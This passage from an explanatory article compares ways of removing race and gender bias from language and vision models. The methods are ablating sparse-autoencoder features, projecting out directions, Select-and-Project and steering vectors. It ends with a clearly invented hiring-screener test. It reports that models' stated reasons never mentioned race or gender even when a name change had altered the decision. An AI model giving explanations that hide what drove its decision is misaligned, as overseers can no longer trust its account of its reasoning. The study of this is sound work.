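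The table shows the results with the text from Meta. Each gap is the average size of the gap across the four anti-discrimination instructions, regardless of which group it favoured. These averages were calculated from the researchers' full results. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap, before → after | Gender gap, before → after | Change in MMLU score | Change in share accepted |
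|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → 0.5 | 0.6 → 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 1.6 | 2.6 → 2.3 | −3.7 | +13.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | −1.1 | +3.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → 1.9 | 6.8 → 2.4 | −0.1 | −6.8 |

The researchers' averages look better for Gemma-3 12B because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. By their method, its gender gap fell from 2.6 percentage points to 0.7. But under one instruction, the gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 points to 5.4, and under another, a 0.5-point gap in favour of women became a 3.2-point gap in favour of men.

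Some of the measured differences are noise, since each gap comes from 222 pairs of applications and one changed decision moves it by 0.45 points. If 5% of pairs get different answers, the 95% margin of error for one instruction is about 3 points. The large falls in race bias are much larger than that. The gender results are convincing only for Mistral, because the other three models had little gender bias to remove.

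The 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate is harder to dismiss. Raising the acceptance rate for White candidates to the rate for Black candidates would have added only about 5 points overall, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient towards everyone. Karvonen and Marks, however, attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias.

The race direction also worked on a clue that the researchers hadn't used to find it. They replaced the names with a college affiliation, either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or not (Georgetown or Emory). In Gemma-3 12B, this produced a gap of 7.6 points in favour of candidates from the historically Black colleges. After the edit, the gap was about 2 points the other way. The direction transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's race subspaces, which had no special effect once the prompt stated race directly.

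These results weaken the case for assigning a method to each kind of bias before testing. Race bias in a hiring decision can respond well to the same edit as gender bias. This may be because the edit doesn't require anyone to choose among thousands of features, which is the step that made the Gemma-2-9B results erratic.

But the hiring test was also easier in some ways, because it had two racial groups instead of four and the model only had to answer yes or no. Karvonen and Marks didn't check whether the edited models could still recognise race or gender, and they didn't edit a random direction for comparison. They always edited both attributes together, so their results can't show what happens to race bias when a developer edits only gender.

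### Where removing SAE features did poorly

SAE features are easier to inspect than an averaged direction. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used them to look for racial associations in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained a classifier to predict from SAE features whether a hospital note was about a Black or a White patient, although only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine use and imprisonment.

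With this feature turned up, the share of patients the model classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Turning up features for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The researchers chose the steering strength partly by how often the model answered "Yes", so 51 and 80 are closer to the largest possible effect than to a typical one. The contrast with the features for White patients is still strong evidence that this feature affects the model's answers.

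The same feature helped reduce bias in a simple task. The models wrote short case histories of patients with a given condition, and the researchers counted how many of the patients were Black.

| Condition (model) | No intervention | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

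Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share of Black patients as better. That is reasonable when the model starts at 99%, but fibroids are more common in Black women, so the right share is neither zero nor an even split. They give no target figure, so it is impossible to tell how much of the bias remained.

Ablation did much worse when the models had to reason about a particular patient. In these tasks, a model either read a medical note and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or read a scenario and decided whether to offer pain medication. The researchers changed only the patient's race and measured how much the log-odds of "Yes" changed. They ablated every race-related feature they had found in the middle layer, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model.

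Ablating features had no visible effect on the racial gap in three of the five tests. It reduced the gap by about 10% for fibroids (0.05 from a baseline of 0.51) and about 17% for gestational hypertension (0.03 from a baseline of 0.18). Ablating features in five layers at once didn't help. Telling the model not to make assumptions about race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "Yes" for White patients.

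Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with medical concepts in the harder tasks. The form of the answer may also matter. In a case history the model has to write the patient's race, so removing a feature for "Black" can directly lower the probability of that word. In the harder tasks the answer is a medical judgement, which race affects through links the model has learned between race and disease. A developer could therefore see a large effect from removing a feature in a test where the model names a group, but almost none on the decision the developer wants to debias.

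Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, found a similar weakness in models that analyze medical images. In one test, Sharma removed the SAE features that correlated with sex or age from RETFound, a model for retinal photographs. Sharma measured the effect using AUC, which shows how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for predicting the patient's sex fell only from 0.559 to 0.551, while the AUC for detecting age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, fell from 0.823 to 0.762.

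Sex was hard to predict from these features to begin with, so there was little to remove. Dropping features damaged diagnosis, probably because the cutoff was a correlation of only 0.05 and many features that weakly track age also help to detect a disease of old age. Projecting out one direction for sex and one for age reduced the AUC for the same disease by only 0.003, and linear classifiers could then predict neither attribute better than chance.

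After projection, a small neural network could still tell whether a patient was over 60, with an AUC of 0.715 compared with 0.722 before. The layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might use information that a linear classifier can't find. A developer therefore has to test the model's decisions, because failing to read race or gender from its activity is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.

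### A proposed repair

*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its method, Select-and-Project, uses SAE features to find an attribute and projection to remove it.

Ordinary ablation subtracts the direction that an SAE uses to rebuild a feature, called the decoder direction. Select-and-Project works instead with the encoder direction, which the SAE uses to detect the feature. The researchers pick the 16 features that differ most between images of men and images of women, then train a linear classifier to tell the two apart from those features alone. The classifier gives each feature a weight $w_i$, which they use to combine the encoder directions $e_i$ into one axis and remove it:

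$$a = \sum_i w_i e_i \qquad\qquad x' = x - \frac{x\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,a$$

The weights are meant to protect information that both groups share. One feature may respond to men and another to women, but both may also respond to human traits such as hair. If their weights have opposite signs, the shared part largely cancels and the axis contains mostly the difference between the groups.

Bărbălau and colleagues tested this on CLIP by searching two sets of face photographs, CelebA and FairFace. They used KL divergence to compare the gender split in the top 500 results with the split in the whole set. For CelebA, they also measured how well hair colour could be identified in the group with the worst result.

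| Method | Gender skew, CelebA | Hair colour AUC, CelebA | Gender skew, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.114 | 0.755 | 0.130 |
| Ordinary ablation, features chosen by a linear classifier | 0.260 | 0.521 | 0.057 |
| Ordinary ablation, features chosen by group differences | 0.061 | 0.528 | – |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 | 0.752 | 0.048 |

Ordinary ablation of features chosen by a linear classifier more than doubled the gender skew on one dataset and more than halved it on the other. Similar instability appeared with race in Gemma-2-9B, so it may be a general problem with ablating selected features.

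On CelebA, the main advantage of Select-and-Project over ordinary ablation is that it preserves other information. Ordinary ablation with better-chosen features reduced the skew more than Select-and-Project did, but it also reduced the ability to identify hair colour almost to chance. The researchers say their method beats ordinary ablation by a factor of 3.2, but that figure is based on the worse of the two ablations.

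This makes it worth trying in a language model, although the evidence is narrow. The experiments covered only gender, and the weighting step works only for attributes with two values, so it would have to be extended to handle four racial groups. The researchers also edited CLIP's final output, where no later layers could restore what they had removed. They acknowledge not addressing the risk of making another bias worse.

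### Why each strength needs its own test

A steering vector can produce a different behaviour when its strength is increased, so testing it at one strength is not enough. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer a language model towards four tasks, such as writing in a negative tone, each at a different strength. At each strength, the vector produced one of the four behaviours and not the other three.

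Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. If debiasing vectors can behave this way, an edit for race and an edit for gender could each pass a test alone but fail when combined.

These vectors are unusual because Hewitt optimised them to behave this way. The experiments prove that such vectors exist, but an averaged race direction may not be one of them. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined a "natural" vector well enough to rule the examples out. A developer can avoid this argument by testing the exact strength and combination they plan to use.

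Edits can also interfere for a much simpler reason. In affine concept editing, suppose the race and gender directions have unit length and overlap with a cosine of $c$. After the edit, the model's position along the race direction is

$$v'\cdot u_{\text{race}} = b_{\text{race}} - c\left(v\cdot u_{\text{gender}} - b_{\text{gender}}\right)$$

If $c$ is zero, every candidate ends up at the race midpoint. Otherwise, a candidate's final position along the race direction depends on their original position along the gender direction. With a cosine of 0.3, two candidates who were 4 units apart on gender would end up 1.2 units apart on race. A developer can prevent this by making the two directions perpendicular before editing.

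An average can also hide failures. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) describes a vector for a single concept working on one prompt and failing on another. It therefore helps to report both the average gap and the number of decisions an edit made worse.

A developer also can't assume that two methods do the same thing just because both target "gender". Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into SAE features in *Behavior Is Not Representation*. The feature that matched the concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. A good result with a steering vector is therefore weak evidence that ablating the SAE feature with the same name will work.

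### Setting up a test for a hiring screener

Suppose a company wants to use Gemma-2-9B to decide which applicants to interview, and finds that the model's decisions vary with the race and gender that an applicant's name suggests. The company and all its results below are invented.

The company first has to decide which attributes should affect the answer. Race and gender shouldn't affect who gets an interview, but education often should. If staff also use the model to answer questions about discrimination law or religious dress, it needs to recognise demographic groups when answering them. The company could then apply the edit only during screening, or require that the edited model still recognise those groups.

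The company next has to choose a reference for judging the model. A good one is that the same résumé should get the same answer under any name. This is better than requiring equal interview rates across all applicants, because real applicants from different groups may have different qualifications. The race gap is then the interview rate with White-associated names minus the rate with Black-associated names, on identical résumés. The company should average the absolute value of this gap over its prompts, so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. For education, the reference would have to come from what each job requires.

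The company then divides its résumés, names and job adverts into three parts. It uses the first to find features and directions, the second to set their strength and the third for the final test. No name or résumé should appear in more than one part. Otherwise, a method could do well by responding to particular names. Karvonen and Marks applied a stricter standard by finding their directions in invented scenarios and testing them on real résumés.

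A test of debiasing methods should compare at least four interventions: ablating attribution features, ablating correlation features, projecting to the midpoint, and a random control. Each should include a plain instruction not to discriminate, because an instruction takes almost no effort to add and did better than ablation in most of the medical tests.

As a control, Sharma shuffled age and sex among the patients and built directions from the shuffled labels in the usual way, rather than picking directions at random. The same kind of control would suit the company well. It could shuffle the race labels among its names, select and ablate features as before, and repeat this 20 times. Any improvement from ablating these features can't come from removing race. This control is fairer than ablating arbitrary features because it includes any effect of the selection procedure.

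### Comparing methods at the same cost

A stronger intervention often changes bias more because it disrupts the model more. In Shan and Mueller's experiments, ablating attribution features raised perplexity far more on average than ablating correlation features did, so the two methods weren't compared at the same level of disruption.

To make the comparison fair, the company can apply each method at partial strength. For ablation and projection, respectively, this means

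$$x' = x - \lambda\sum_{i} f_i(x)\,v_i \qquad\qquad x' = x - \lambda\left(x\cdot u - b\right)u$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full strength). On the second part of its data, the company raises $\lambda$ for each method until perplexity on ordinary text has risen by 2%. If a method reaches full strength before that, the company tests it at full strength. Each method then gets the same budget for damaging the model.

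*A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* (2024) reports that steering vectors often degrade a model's performance considerably, and recommends checking perplexity on high-quality text and scores on small versions of standard benchmarks. The company should also track the overall interview rate, because a perplexity test could easily miss a shift in that rate like the one in Gemma-3 12B.

However, a fall in accuracy doesn't always mean the model has become worse at its task. In one of Sharma's datasets, patients with glaucoma were older than the healthy people, so a classifier could do well by detecting age. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC by up to 0.09, but the loss was no longer detectable when Sharma compared patients with healthy people of similar age. Similarly, if the company's past managers favoured men, a model that ignores gender will be worse at predicting their decisions.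 The company should measure accuracy separately for men, for women and for each racial group.

### Changing the format

Shan and Mueller's race results depended on whether the label came before or after the item. The company can test for a similar effect by comparing résumés with the applicant's name at the top to the same résumés with the name at the end. It should also include the company description and hiring rules that the screener will be given in actual use.

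Asking for an explanation is another change of format that can alter the result. In the tests with the text from Meta, the race gap mostly disappeared in three leading models when they gave a short reason before answering. It returned when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The explanations didn't help reveal the bias, because none mentioned race or gender, even for résumés where changing the name and pronouns had changed the decision. Ahsan and Wallace also found no mention of race in the explanations from their steered models.

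### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for 4,000 résumés. If one résumé in ten gets a different answer when the name changes, the margin of error for a gap is about one percentage point.

| Invented results | Race gap, name at top | Race gap, name at end | Gender gap, name at top | Gender gap, name at end | Name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 95% |
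| **Aimed at race** | | | | | |
| Attribution features | 4.0 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 94% |
| Correlation features | 7.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 86% |
| Projection to midpoint | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 93% |
| Shuffled labels | 7.5 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 95% |
| **Aimed at gender** | | | | | |
| Attribution features | 7.8 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 94% |
| Correlation features | 8.1 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 94% |
| Projection to midpoint | 11.0 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 94% |
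| Shuffled labels | 7.9 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 95% |

For race, ablating attribution features halves the gap when the name is at the top of the prompt but widens it by three points when the name is at the end. The company should reject this method, even if most of its prompts have the name at the top, because it can't predict how the next change of format will affect the gap. Ablating correlation features does no better than ablating features chosen using shuffled labels, and it damages recognition. Projection reduces the gap in both formats.

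For gender, projection and attribution both work, and the difference between them is within the margin of error. But projecting out gender raises the race gap by about three points, while ablating attribution features doesn't. Debiasing studies have often found this kind of spillover, so the company should also check for it in age, disability and any other attribute its résumés reveal.

A rule against sign changes should allow for noise. If a method moves a gap from 0.4 points in favour of men to 0.3 in favour of women, the change is unimportant. The company should reject a method if, in any format, it increases the absolute size of a gap by more than both the margin of error and the spread of the shuffled controls.

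So far, projection has worked better for race and attribution for gender, but the company still has to test the two together. If the combination leaves a race gap of 2 points but raises the gender gap to 6, the two edits interfere and the company can't use both. It could instead try projecting out race and gender at once, as Karvonen and Marks did. This might work even though projecting out gender alone widened the race gap, because the joint edit also holds the race direction near its midpoint. If the joint edit leaves both gaps below 2 points, the company should use projection for both biases, even though attribution worked better for gender when each bias was tested separately.

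If no method passes, the company shouldn't deploy the least bad one. Removing names from the résumés would be worth testing, but a college or club can still reveal race, as Howard and Morehouse did. People may have to make the decisions until a method works.

A passing result applies only to the model the company tested. When Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on the small glaucoma dataset, its accuracy stayed the same, but the correlation between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. If the company retrains its screener on new hiring decisions, it needs to find the directions again and repeat the whole test.
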